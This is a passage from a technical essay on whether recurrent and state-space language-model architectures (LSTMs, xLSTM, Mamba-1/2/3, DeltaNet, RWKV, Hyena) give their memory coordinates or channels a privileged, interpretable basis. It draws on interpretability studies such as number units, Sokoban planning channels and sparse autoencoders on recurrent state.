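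| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10% |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | drop under 10% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | drop under 10% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | drop under 10% | 54.0% |

The gates of the two units behave much as in the example with the quotation and the line. When the model reads a singular subject, unit 988's forget gate clears the old value and its input gate opens to store the new one. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate stays nearly closed, so "cars" cannot overwrite "boy". The output gate opens when the model is about to predict the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

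A third unit, 1150, seems to control this timing. Lakretz and colleagues found it by predicting how deeply nested each word is in its sentence. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after that verb, even when another verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes both number units toward keeping their stored values.

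The model also stores grammatical number in a more distributed way. A classifier could read the subject's number from the other units, but only until the next noun, whose number then replaced it. Ten of these units were individually sensitive to the last noun's number, and removing them hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did. The network therefore uses dedicated cells for number when it must préserve it for a long time, and a distributed code otherwise. This is what one would expect if controlling each cell's memory independently favours storing one variable per cell.

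That leaves 13 of the 1,300 units with a described role. The study looked only at agreement and nesting, so some of the others may have roles it didn't test for, but the activity of the remaining units that tracked nesting was not easy to interpret.

### Whether the gates explain the readable cells

Gates don't guarantee that a cell has a meaning, since other LSTMs with the same kinds of gates have turned out much less readable. *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (2023) examined a 50-unit network that predicted play in a strategic game. A classifier could extract the players' level of reasoning from the whole hidden vector, but inspecting the units one by one revealed none of the expected variables. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that each word changes almost every unit.

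Where readable cells exist, it is hard to say whether the gates produced them. None of the three classic studies rotated the memory and repeated its measurement, as Bau and colleagues did for image classifiers. Donnelly and Roegiest compared the sentiment unit only with random units, which are also coordinates, so their comparison doesn't show whether coordinates are more readable than other directions.

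The ablations of units 776 and 988 partly make up for this. If the plural feature pointed in a random direction across a layer of 650 units, each unit would hold on average 1/650 of its squared length, and removing one would hardly affect accuracy. Accuracy instead fell from 92% to 48%, which is good evidence that the feature lies close to one axis. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in models with other random seeds and settings.

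The cause of the alignment is much less certain. Tanh singles out the same axes as the gates. Karpathy and colleagues also trained plain recurrent networks and GRUs, but they showed individual cells only from their best LSTMs, so their results don't separate the effect of the gates from that of tanh. The optimizer could also be the cause, because RMSProp and Adam both rescale each weight's gradient separately. Karpathy and colleagues used RMSProp, and Radford and colleagues used Adam.

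The task may also explain why the variables are so easy to name. Source code contains quotations, comments and indentation, and a model needs to keep track of them to predict the next character. Sentiment is similarly useful for predicting reviews. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) finds that LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks all track sentiment by moving along a line in the hidden space, although most of their units have no clear interpretation. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) finds that later language models also represent sentiment mostly along a single direction. A single direction for sentiment therefore needs no special explanation, and the gates could at most explain why that direction was so close to a coordinate axis in one LSTM.

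### Channels in a network that plays Sokoban

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) interpreted most of the units in a gated network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of cells that share the same weights, with one cell for each square of the board.

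Inspecting all 96 channels yielded labels for 75 and no pattern in the other 21. Many channels represent future moves. A typical one is active on the squares from which the network will later push a box to the right. Fifty-nine channels store planned paths. Clearing what they had stored from the previous step lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing an equal number of path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%.

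*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compared single channels of the network's hidden state with other directions. It trained linear probes on all the channels, which could use any direction. For predicting a move to the right, the best single channel had an F1 score of 91.7 and the probe 92.2. For a move to the left, the scores were 85.1 and 85.0. Since the probes did about as well as the best single channels, those channels must carry nearly all the information a linear probe can use, and the features may lie close to them. Sparse autoencoder features scored an average of 5.9 points lower than single channels.

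Editing the box-movement channels made the network take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for editing along a probe's direction. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Yet the forget gates can't contribute much to this. Replacing them with their average values at the start of every move lowered the success rate by only 2.66%, while doing the same to the input or output gates left the network unable to solve any puzzle. Most of the plan reaches the next step through the output h and the recurrent weights rather than through the memory cells. The forget gates might still have mattered earlier in training, but the argument that cells need independent retention doesn't explain this network well. The other gates, tanh and Adam remain possible causes.

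The same study takes a different approach to the two convolutional layers that process the image of the board. These layers have no nonlinearity between them, so their individual weights have no privileged basis. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of both layers with the next set of weights and interpreted only the product.

### Shared gates in xLSTM

Some newer recurrent networks give up separate forget gates. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, scaled the LSTM up to compete with transformers and used two kinds of memory. The sLSTM keeps individual cells with gates, as in the original. The mLSTM stores a whole matrix C, to which it adds the product of a value vector v and a key vector k at each step, and which it reads with a query vector q:

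Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ, with the output oₜ ⊙ (Cₜqₜ), up to a normalising factor

*Classification of assembly tasks combining multiple primitive actions using Transformers and xLSTMs* (2025) explains that the mLSTM computes its input and forget gates from weight vectors, so each gate is a single number, while the output gate has a full weight matrix. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) writes the forget step as fₜ times the identity matrix. Because all the cells share one forget gate, that gate singles out no axes in the memory matrix.

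The output gate in an mLSTM gives the rows of the memory matrix C a privileged basis, but not the columns. The rows correspond to the coordinates of the values. Because the gate multiplies each coordinate of Cq by its own number, these coordinates can be reordered and rescaled but not mixed. The columns correspond to the coordinates of the keys, which can undergo any invertible change of basis if the queries undergo the matching one, as in attention without RoPE. Two mLSTMs can therefore have completely different columns and still compute the same function.

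An individual entry of C is therefore a poor candidate for an interpretable unit, though a whole row is at least well defined up to scale. This applies to 42 of the 48 blocks in the version of xLSTM with seven mLSTM blocks for each sLSTM block. Beck and colleagues cite the number, syntax and sentiment units as evidence of what LSTM cells can store, but most of the memory in their design is not made up of separately gated cells.

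## Diagonal state matrices and the coordinates of a recurrent state

An LSTM singles out its memory cells because each has its own forget gate, whereas an mLSTM's single forget gate doesn't favor any coordinates. The same issue is simpler in state-space layers, which form the core of Mamba and several other alternatives to the transformer, because their recurrence is linear. With no tanh to single out the axes, whether the recurrence does so depends on the matrix that multiplies the state at each step.

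### A linear memory and its changes of basis

A state-space layer keeps a state h with N entries, called state coordinates. In the simplest case it reads one number xₜ at each step and produces one number yₜ:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

The recurrence multiplies the old state by the state matrix A, adds the input times the vector B, and uses the vector C to compute the output from the new state. A language model runs a separate recurrence for each channel of the vector that represents a token.

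Suppose we store Th instead of h, for some invertible matrix T. Multiplying the first equation by T and inserting T⁻¹T where needed gives

Thₜ = (TAT⁻¹)(Thₜ₋₁) + (TB)xₜ

yₜ = (CT⁻¹)(Thₜ).

The layer with parameters (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) therefore produces the same outputs as the layer with (A, B, C). Control theorists call this change of parameters a similarity transformation. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, shows that the two layers' outputs also match when A, B and C change with the input, provided T stays fixed.

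If a layer can store any matrix A, every T is available and the state coordinates have no individual meaning. Most recent designs store only a diagonal A because it is faster. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) explains that S4, the model that made this family practical, used a more complicated matrix, and that its successors DSS and S4D showed that a diagonal one made much of this complexity unnecessary. Diagonal matrices also made training take less computation. A computer can process a long sequence in parallel by multiplying the matrices of successive steps together, and for N coordinates each product takes about N³ operations with dense matrices and N with diagonal ones.

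### Distinct and repeated decays

A 45-degree rotation turns the state matrix A = diag(0.9, 0.5) into a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). This matrix is no longer diagonal, so a layer that stores one number per coordinate cannot represent it. By contrast, no rotation R changes the state matrix A = 0.9I, which multiplies both coordinates by 0.9, because R(0.9I)R⁻¹ = 0.9I.

The rotated version of the first layer computes the same function. With B = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1), an input of 1 gives an output of 1 − 1 = 0 immediately and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 one step later. The rotation changes B to (0, 1.41) and C to (1.41, 0). The immediate output is again 0, and the next is 1.41 × 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.4. A layer with a dense state matrix could use either version, but a diagonal layer can use only the original.

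As with an LSTM's forget gates, T can mix two coordinates only if their decays are equal. If all the decays differ, T can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. For diag(0.9, 0.9, 0.5), T can mix the first two coordinates in any invertible way but must keep the third separate.

We can rescale a state coordinate here because no tanh fixes its scale. The layer's output stays the same if we multiply the coordinate and its entry in B by −10 and divide its entry in C by −10. The sign and size of a single state coordinate therefore carry no information unless we also know its entry in C.

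Decays that are almost equal determine the coordinates only weakly. Rotating diag(0.999, 0.998) by 45 degrees gives off-diagonal entries of 0.0005, half the difference between the two decays. A diagonal layer that ignored these entries would make almost the same predictions over short stretches of text, and the error would become noticeable only over hundreds of steps.

A dense state matrix can also have special directions. The matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 0.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.5. These directions are its eigenvectors, and a researcher could find them even though neither lies on a coordinate axis. S4 is an example. According to Rochau, its state matrix has distinct eigenvalues at initialisation and can almost always be diagonalised after training, although this is not guaranteed. In S4D, by contrast, the stored coordinates are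 already the special directions.

### One basis for every input

In selective models such as Mamba, the transition from one state to the next depends on the current token, so the model has a family of transition matrices Aₜ. Rochau applies a classical theorem of linear algebra to this family. A single fixed basis makes every Aₜ diagonal exactly when each Aₜ can be diagonalised and every two of them commute, meaning that applying them in either order has the same effect.

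This theorem gives conditions for such a basis to exist, but not for it to be unique. For example, if every transition is a multiple of the identity, the conditions hold trivially, but every basis works. The basis is unique up to order and scale only if every pair of coordinates has different decays on at least one input, and that input can vary from pair to pair. The recurrence gives a reason to study individual state coordinates only when the basis is unique in this sense.

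A transition can also fail the first condition. One of the two recurrences in H3, a predecessor of Mamba, shifts each entry of the state by one place and drops the last. With two entries, it sends (3, 1) to (0, 3) and then to (0, 0). No basis makes this matrix diagonal, because a diagonal matrix that sends every state to zero in two steps would do so in one. A state coordinate can still have a clear meaning without a diagonal transition, since here the first can hold the current input, the second the previous one, and so on.

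The theorem also requires the basis to stay fixed. If it could change, then with a decay of 0.5 we could store 2ᵗ times the state after t steps. The stored number would not decay, but B would have to double at each step and C would have to halve. Rochau shows that a basis that changes along the sequence can turn any invertible transitions into the identity, whether or not they commute. However, B and C may then depend on the whole preceding text instead of the last few tokens.

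### S4D and the three versions of Mamba

S4D uses the same state matrix for every input and allows complex diagonal entries. Each complex coordinate is equivalent to two real ones, and multiplying it by a complex number rotates and rescales that plane. For example, a pair that rotates by 30 degrees and keeps 95% of its length at each step makes a full turn in 12 steps and loses half its length in about 13.5. If the diagonal entries are distinct, the complex basis in which the matrix is diagonal is unique up to order and scale. But scaling by a complex number can rotate a plane, so S4D determines the planes but not the axes within them.

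Mamba-1 uses real decays. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, set out its equations. Each channel has its own diagonal matrix A with negative entries and computes a positive step size Δₜ from the input. The transition is

Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA).

If A has the entries −1 and −2, a step size of 0.1 gives decays of 0.90 and 0.82, while a step size of 1 gives 0.37 and 0.14. A larger step size makes the channel's earlier state decay faster and gives the current token more weight. The decays change with every token but remain distinct, so within each channel the basis that makes the state matrix diagonal is unique up to order and scale.

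The vectors Bₜ and Cₜ also depend on the input, and all the channels in a layer share them, so any reordering or rescaling of the state coordinates must apply to every channel at once. If we swapped the first two coordinates in one channel alone, that channel would need a different B from the others. If two coordinates have different decays in even one channel, they cannot be mixed anywhere in the layer. We can therefore speak of, say, the fifth state coordinate of a whole Mamba-1 layer.

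Mamba-2 replaces these separate decays with one number αₜ for a whole head, which is a group of P channels. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write its recurrence as

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜᵀ,

where h now has N rows and P columns. Any invertible N × N matrix T commutes with αₜI, so the recurrence places no restriction on T at all. For a head with 128 state coordinates, T contains 16,384 numbers to choose. Rochau puts Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in the same class, because a fixed real basis makes the transitions diagonal in both. They differ completely in uniqueness.

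Mamba-3 adds rotation by dividing the state into pairs of coordinates. Each transition shrinks all the pairs by the same factor ρₜ but rotates each pair by its own angle, which depends on the input. As with S4D, this fixes the plane of each pair but not the axes within it, although two pairs that always rotated by the same angle could still mix.

For efficiency, Lahoti and colleagues rotate the vectors B and C by the accumulated angle instead of rotating the state. They call this the RoPE trick, after the position encoding used in transformers. As a result, the axes for each pair of coordinates in the stored state rotate along the sequence. Anyone reading the state from a running Mamba-3 model has to undo the accumulated rotation before comparing the values at two positions.

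### Gated linear attention, DeltaNet and RWKV-7

Gated linear attention stores keys and values in a matrix, as an mLSTM does, with one row for each coordinate of the keys. Each row has its own decay, which the layer computes from the current token. The decays can change independently, whereas in a Mamba-1 channel one step size controls all the decays. The key coordinates are therefore unique up to order and scale. The columns share their decays, so the recurrence lets the value coordinates mix freely. In an mLSTM it is the other way round.

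DeltaNet has no basis in which all its transitions are diagonal. Before it stores a new value under a key k, it multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, which removes some of what the state already holds in that direction. For β = 1, a state of (1, 0), and the keys (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), applying the first key erases the state, and the second leaves it at zero. In the opposite order, the second key leaves (0.5, −0.5) and the first reduces that to (0, −0.5). The results differ, so the two transitions do not commute, as they would if both were diagonal in the same basis.

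Rochau proves that, for typical weights, this rules out a common diagonal basis, real or complex, for DeltaNet, its gated version and RWKV-7. RWKV-7 subtracts a matrix of the same simple kind from a diagonal one. A DeltaNet whose keys all pointed along one line would be an exception.

RWKV-7 has a privileged basis even though no choice of coordinates makes its whole transition diagonal. The diagonal part of the transition gives each coordinate its own decay, and a rotation would generally turn that part into a matrix that the layer cannot store. DeltaNet's recurrence, by contrast, treats all rotated bases alike, because a rotation T turns I − βkkᵀ into I − β(Tk)(Tk)ᵀ, which is the transition for the rotated key.

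The table assumes typical weights and covers the recurrence alone.

| Layer | Transition | Bases that make every transition diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | Fixed complex diagonal | One complex basis, which fixes planes |
| Mamba-1 | Separate real decays, one step size per channel | One, up to order and scale |
| Gated linear attention | Separate decay for each key coordinate | One for the keys, up to order and scale |
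| Mamba-2 | One decay per head | All |
| Mamba-3 | One decay per head, separate angles | One complex basis, which fixes planes |
| DeltaNet | Identity minus a rank-one matrix | None |
| RWKV-7 | Diagonal minus a rank-one matrix | None |

### Operations on the write and read vectors

The layer must also be able to apply the change of basis to B and C. If it computes them with free weight matrices, those matrices can absorb T. An elementwise operation after the matrices can prevent this, which fixes the state coordinates even when the recurrence does not.

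Mamba-1 applies the activation function SiLU to the channels, then computes B and C from the result by matrix multiplication. The matrices that produce B and C can therefore absorb a change of basis T, so only the unequal decays fix Mamba-1's state coordinates.

Mamba-2 passes B and C through a short convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted sum of its values at the last few tokens. Each entry has its own weights, so a change of basis can mix two entries only if their weights are proportional. In the released code, SiLU is then applied to every entry of B and C. By the test for elementwise nonlinearities, the only changes of basis compatible with SiLU are permutations.

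So although Mamba-2's recurrence alone does not favor any basis for the state, a full Mamba-2 layer constrains its state coordinates more tightly than Mamba-1, whose coordinates can be rescaled. The source of this privilege also suggests a way to interpret the coordinates. Each entry of B is computed much like a neuron in an MLP layer, and it determines how strongly the current token writes to one state coordinate in every head that shares B. An interpretation of that coordinate could start with the tokens that make its entry in B large.

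Mamba-3 omits the convolution and its accompanying SiLU. Lahoti and colleagues instead divide B and C by their root mean square and add learned biases. Each pair of coordinates can still be rotated, because the division preserves directions and the biases can be rotated along with B and C. If the normalisation includes a learned gain for each coordinate, unequal gains within a pair would single out its axes.

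### What a timescale tells us

A state coordinate with a constant decay holds a weighted sum of past inputs, in which older inputs count for less. As with an LSTM's forget gate, the decay sets how fast they fade. Each such coordinate has its own timescale, which one can read directly from the weights.

A timescale gives a coordinate some meaning, but only about how far back its memory goes. The information it stores depends on the input and on B. A coordinate with a long memory could store a document's topic, its language, or a mixture of the two. In Mamba-1, the timescale itself varies with the step size at each token.

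Separate timescales also seem to be of limited use for language modelling. Mamba-2 replaced them with one shared timescale per head, and Lahoti and colleagues report that the successive simplifications from S4 to Mamba-2 largely preserved language-modelling performance. If a model can do nearly as well without separate timescales, training puts little pressure on it to assign a different feature to each one.

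A layer can use rotation to represent a definite variable, such as whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. It turns a pair of coordinates by 180 degrees at each 1 and leaves the pair unchanged at each 0, so the pair points one way if the count of ones is even and the opposite way if it is odd. A real decay factor between 0 and 1 can't do this because multiplying by it never reverses a direction.

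In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) compared Mamba-3 on small tasks with variants that kept the same two coupled coordinates but could not oscillate, to check that coupling alone was not enough.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
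| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Coupled, decaying at two rates | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |

The scores are scaled accuracies in percent. A rotation by a fixed angle doesn't help because it tracks the number of tokens rather than the number of ones. The results show that the models need input-dependent rotation for these tasks, but not that a single pair holds the answer in each trained network, since the comparison measures accuracy without examining the state.

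### Rotations in a trained language model

Liang and Song also examined Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The angles of some representative pairs oscillated at different speeds as the model processed text, but Liang and Song did not attach linguistic meaning to any of them. Their main evidence comes from interventions on the angles of all the pairs.

On long passages from books, the standard version of the model had a perplexity of 20.6 with 64,000 tokens of context. Shuffling the angles among the pairs raised it to 149, setting them to zero raised it to 851, and reversing their signs raised it to 1,527. Permuting the decays raised it to 125. In a second version, whose heads exchange more information with the state at each step, permuting the decays raised perplexity only from 20.5 to 24.9, but shuffling the angles still raised it to 65.7.

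It clearly matters which pair has which angle, but this result follows partly from how the intervention works. Shuffling the entries of B and C in the same way as the angles would leave the model computing exactly the same function. Shuffling the angles alone breaks the match between how a pair turns and how the model writes to it and reads from it. The damage shows that the model relies on this match, which it would do whether each pair stored one concept or a mixture of many.

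Another experiment shows the match between the rotations of B and C directly. During the last 100 tokens of a long passage, removing the rotation from B alone raised perplexity to 186, and removing it from C alone raised it to 251. Removing it from both raised perplexity only to 43, because the model can still read what it writes during those 100 tokens, though it misreads what it stored before them.

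The rotations seem to affect the state as a whole. At the longest context, the cosine similarity between the retained state and each new write averaged 0.29 with rotation and 0.47 without it. Without rotation, the state also grew by about a quarter. Liang and Song suggest that turning the old state away from new writes keeps the two from accumulating in the same direction.

Models trained from scratch stayed stable well beyond their training context length both with and without rotation, so rotation is not the only way to keep a long memory stable. Rotation lowered perplexity on long texts at both model sizes tested. On a set of practical long-context tasks, it raised the average score from 10.61 to 13.22 at 444 million parameters but made almost no difference at 187 million.

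### Recall by hashing

Koren and colleagues describe in more detail what a Mamba state contains during associative recall. In this task, the model receives a list of key-value pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7 and must later output 3 when B appears again. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the obvious solution is to store a V-by-V table in which a 1 marks each pair. With 1,024 tokens, this table has over a million entries, far more than a small state can hold.

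They first constructed a compressed solution by hand. A convolution places each key next to the value that follows it. The layer then gives every token a short code and adds the outer product of the value's code and the key's code to the state. To answer a query, it multiplies the state by the query's code. If the codes of different keys are nearly orthogonal, the result is close to the code of the matching value because the other values nearly cancel.

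A single channel with two state coordinates shows why such a state looks unstructured. Suppose key A has the code (0.6, 0.8), key B has the code (−0.8, 0.6), and the channel stores 5 under A and 2 under B. The state is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 5.2). Neither coordinate equals a stored value, but taking the inner product of the state with each code recovers the stored values, giving 0.84 + 4.16 = 5 for A and −1.12 + 3.12 = 2 for B.

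A real model needs far more codes than it has dimensions, so it keeps them in superposition, with some interference in each reading. Koren and colleagues call it linear hashing, because a linear map assigns each token a short code, much as a hash table assigns each key a short address. They also derive how often recall should succeed with N state coordinates, an embedding of D dimensions and F stored pairs. For a single query,

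p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 tokens, 16 pairs and 16 state coordinates, the formula gives a success rate of 97% for D = 64 and 61% for D = 32. The accuracy of trained models followed this curve closely.

In a trained model, the recurrent state looked like random numbers. Multiplying it on one side by the matrices that turn tokens into read vectors, and on the other by the matrices that turn the output into tokens, gave a table over the vocabulary whose large entries matched the pairs in the text. This works because the table does not depend on the basis. If a change of basis T changes the state coordinates, it changes the read vectors in the opposite way, and the two changes cancel.

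Following the same reasoning, they checked the weights by comparing only products of matrices in which the basis cancels, because two models could implement the hand-built solution in different bases and have no weights in common. In a trained linear model, these products had almost exactly the predicted structure.

However, Koren and colleagues got these results from a simplified model, with the gates, nonlinearities and step size removed and A set to the identity. With A = I, every basis of the state is equally good, so nothing made the stored pairs line up with the coordinates. The state's random appearance is what we would expect from this symmetry, and it doesn't show whether the separate decays of a full Mamba-1 would make features more likely to align with the axes.

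The evidence on full Mamba concerns its capacity. A one-layer model with all its parts intact followed a curve of the same shape after Koren and colleagues halved one constant to fit the data. Pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters also recalled less as the number of facts grew, and those with the largest state recalled the most. This makes it plausible that full models also compress keys and values into a limited space, but they could do so in many ways, including some in which the coordinates matter. Koren and colleagues leave that question to future work.

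Even in a full model, this task is poorly suited to testing for alignment. The model must keep every pair until the queries arrive, which favours decays close to 1 for all coordinates. Nearly equal decays constrain the basis only weakly. A task in which some facts are needed for longer than others would be a better test.

### Features as directions in the state

If the features in a recurrent state are directions rather than coordinates, a sparse autoencoder might find them. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained one on the state of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with Gated DeltaNet layers. At each token, such a layer adds the outer product of a key and a value to a 128 × 128 state matrix. Each atom, or entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, is also an outer product, so it has the same form as something the model could write.

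This shape let Young test atoms directly. At a token where an atom was active, Young replaced the model's own write with the atom, at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and let the model continue. Young then compared the model's predictions with those of the untouched model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, inserting the atom gave predictions closer to the original than deleting the write without replacing it.

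Deletion is fairly easy to beat. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 after deletion and 2.02 with a random atom, so the atom preserved much of the write's effect. In layer 1, the medians were 2.07, 2.82 and 3.58, and most of the effect was lost even with the atom.

Some atoms have recognisable triggers. One is active at punctuation next to list numerals, and another on fragments of newly introduced proper nouns. Only 316 of the 2,048 atoms for the main head studied were ever active on the held-out data. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting weights, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in the new dictionary. The individual atoms therefore depend on the autoencoder's training run, though the triggers may be real properties of the text.

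The test also worked on a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, where atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. Young treats this model's write as a diagonal update and gives the atoms the same form, but in the equations of Lahoti and colleagues, a Mamba-2 head adds an outer product, as Gated DeltaNet does. This discrepancy makes it hard to support Young's claim that differences between the two models come from the form of their writes. In a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, atoms did no better than deletion (48%), even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the small model. Accurate reconstruction is evidently not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the pieces the model uses.

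Young could also steer the small Qwen model by writing to its state along directions computed from the output weights, each meant to make a target word more likely. With strong writes at three consecutive positions, words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. Because the directions came from the output weights rather than the state's axes, even the successful edits are not evidence that the state can be read one coordinate at a time. A direct test would compare the coordinates of a Mamba-1 layer's state with those of the same state after a rotation.

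## Channels in Mamba, Hyena and RWKV

A Mamba layer keeps a separate set of state coordinates for each channel of the token vector. Even if training mixes features freely across the state coordinates, the channels may still be special, because a value in one channel can reach later tokens only through that channel. Hyena and RWKV, two other alternatives to attention, also work along the sequence one channel at a time.

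### Mixing each channel separately

We can picture a text inside a network as a table with one row per token and one column per channel. An MLP layer works on each row separately. A channel-independent mixing layer works on each column separately:

yₜ[c] = K_c(t, 1)x₁[c] + K_c(t, 2)x₂[c] + … + K_c(t, t)xₜ[c]

Here K_c(t, j) is the share of token j's value in channel c that reaches token t. The whole array K_c is the channel's filter.

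Suppose there are dense matrices on both sides of the layer, and we apply an invertible matrix T to every token's vector before the mixing. To restore the output, we need a fixed matrix B that has the same effect afterwards. Comparing the contribution of channel b to channel a in the two cases gives

T_ab K_a = B_ab K_b.

If every channel has the same filter, B = T satisfies this for any T, so the channels can be rotated freely. Otherwise, T can mix two channels only if one channel's filter is the same constant multiple of the other's at every pair of positions.

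For example, suppose the first channel keeps half of its memory at each step and the second keeps 90%. An input of (1, 1) followed by zeros becomes (0.5, 0.9) after one step and (0.001, 0.35) after ten, so the vector starts on the diagonal and ends up almost on the second axis. An input of (0, 1) shrinks but keeps its direction. A later layer with fixed weights can therefore read a feature on an axis in the same direction after any delay, but a feature on the diagonal changes direction over time.

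If two features lie along the diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), then ten steps later they have become (0.001, 0.35) and (0.001, −0.35), which nearly cancel if both are present. If the network needs only one of them for long, it does better to put that one in the second channel and the other in the first. The argument is the same as for an LSTM's forget gates and has the same limit, since training only weakly favors separating features across channels with similar filters.

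### One token's path through a Mamba block

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the steps of a Mamba block in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. The residual stream of the 370-million-parameter model they studied has 1,024 coordinates.

After normalisation, two dense matrices each expand the token's vector to 2,048 entries, called the inner channels. One result, x, goes on to the recurrence, and the other, z, controls a gate.

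Next, x passes through a depthwise convolution, which replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three before it. Each channel has its own four weights. A channel with a weight of 1 on the previous token and 0 elsewhere would delay its values by one token. An ordinary convolution would also mix the channels and need about 16.8 million weights instead of 8,192.

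The activation function SiLU then acts on every entry, and each channel enters its own recurrence. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) points out that the layer computes the recurrence's parameters from all the channels, then runs the recurrence in each channel separately. Channel 8 can therefore influence how quickly channel 7's memory decays, but it cannot put its own value into that memory.

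Finally, the block multiplies the recurrence's output by SiLU(z), channel by channel. A dense matrix maps the 2,048 results back to 1,024 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream.

### Where the privileged basis lies

The different filters already prevent most mixing of the inner channels. The SiLU before the recurrence is stricter and allows only permutations, even if all the filters are identical. Before the convolution, we can also rescale a channel or flip its sign if we adjust its four convolution weights to compensate. After the SiLU, a channel's sign and scale are fixed. The gate also requires that any reordering of x be applied to z.

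These per-channel operations do not act directly on the residual stream. The block reads the stream only through the two dense input matrices and writes to it only through the dense output matrix. After folding in the normalisation gains, we can rotate the stream and adjust these matrices to match, as in a transformer. The architecture therefore gives the coordinates of a Mamba model's residual stream no special status, though Adam may.

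Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of the layers from their model with little loss of accuracy on their task. They suggest this might mean that the stream has a privileged basis that all layers share, though they also offer other explanations. But a shared way of encoding information would survive a rotation of the whole stream, so it would not show that the coordinate axes are special.

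The channels in a Mamba-2 head share one decay, so the recurrence applies the same filter to all of them and would allow any invertible mixing within the head. The recurrence alone therefore distinguishes heads but not the channels inside them, as in attention. But the convolution, SiLU and gate act on single channels, so a full Mamba-2 block has privileged channels too. Unlike in Mamba, one channel can't specialise in short memory while another in the same head specialises in long memory.

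### Hyena's filters and RWKV's token shift

Hyena uses a convolution as long as the text instead of a recurrent state. It computes several projections of each token and convolves one of them, using a separate filter for each channel. A small network generates these filters from the distance between tokens, so longer filters do not need more parameters. Hyena then multiplies the result elementwise by another projection. Ali and colleagues classify this as fixed mixing, in which the input affects only the elementwise multiplications. Each Hyena channel therefore applies the same filter to every text, unlike a Mamba channel, whose filter changes with the text.

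Hyena's inner channels can be reordered and rescaled but generally not mixed. Mixing would fail even if all the filters were equal, because Hyena multiplies each channel by its own gate, and the gates vary independently. Dense projections again separate these channels from the residual stream.

The original RWKV gives each channel a learned decay. Each channel takes a weighted average of its own past values. An older token's weight shrinks exponentially with distance and also depends on a key computed from that token. A gate then multiplies the average. Because the decays and keys differ between channels, the values can't be mixed across channels, but the next matrix can absorb a change in their scale.

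RWKV also has an operation called token shift, which comes before the dense matrices. It blends each token's vector with the previous one, using a learned weight μ for each coordinate:

x′ₜ = μ ⊙ xₜ + (1 − μ) ⊙ xₜ₋₁

RWKV blends the current token with the previous one in the normalised residual stream, so its residual stream can be rotated less freely than Mamba's. Suppose the current token's weights in two coordinates are 0.8 and 0.2. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the same blend requires multiplying the current token by a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). RWKV stores only one weight per coordinate, so it cannot represent the 0.3s. The next dense matrix cannot absorb them either, because it would have to multiply the current token and the previous one by different matrices. A rotation can therefore mix only coordinates that have equal weights.

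### Hidden attention and memory length

Ali and colleagues show that each Mamba channel has its own attention matrix, although the model never computes it explicitly. Unrolling the recurrence gives the share of token j that reaches token i:

α(i, j) = CᵢĀᵢĀᵢ₋₁ … Āⱼ₊₁B̄ⱼ

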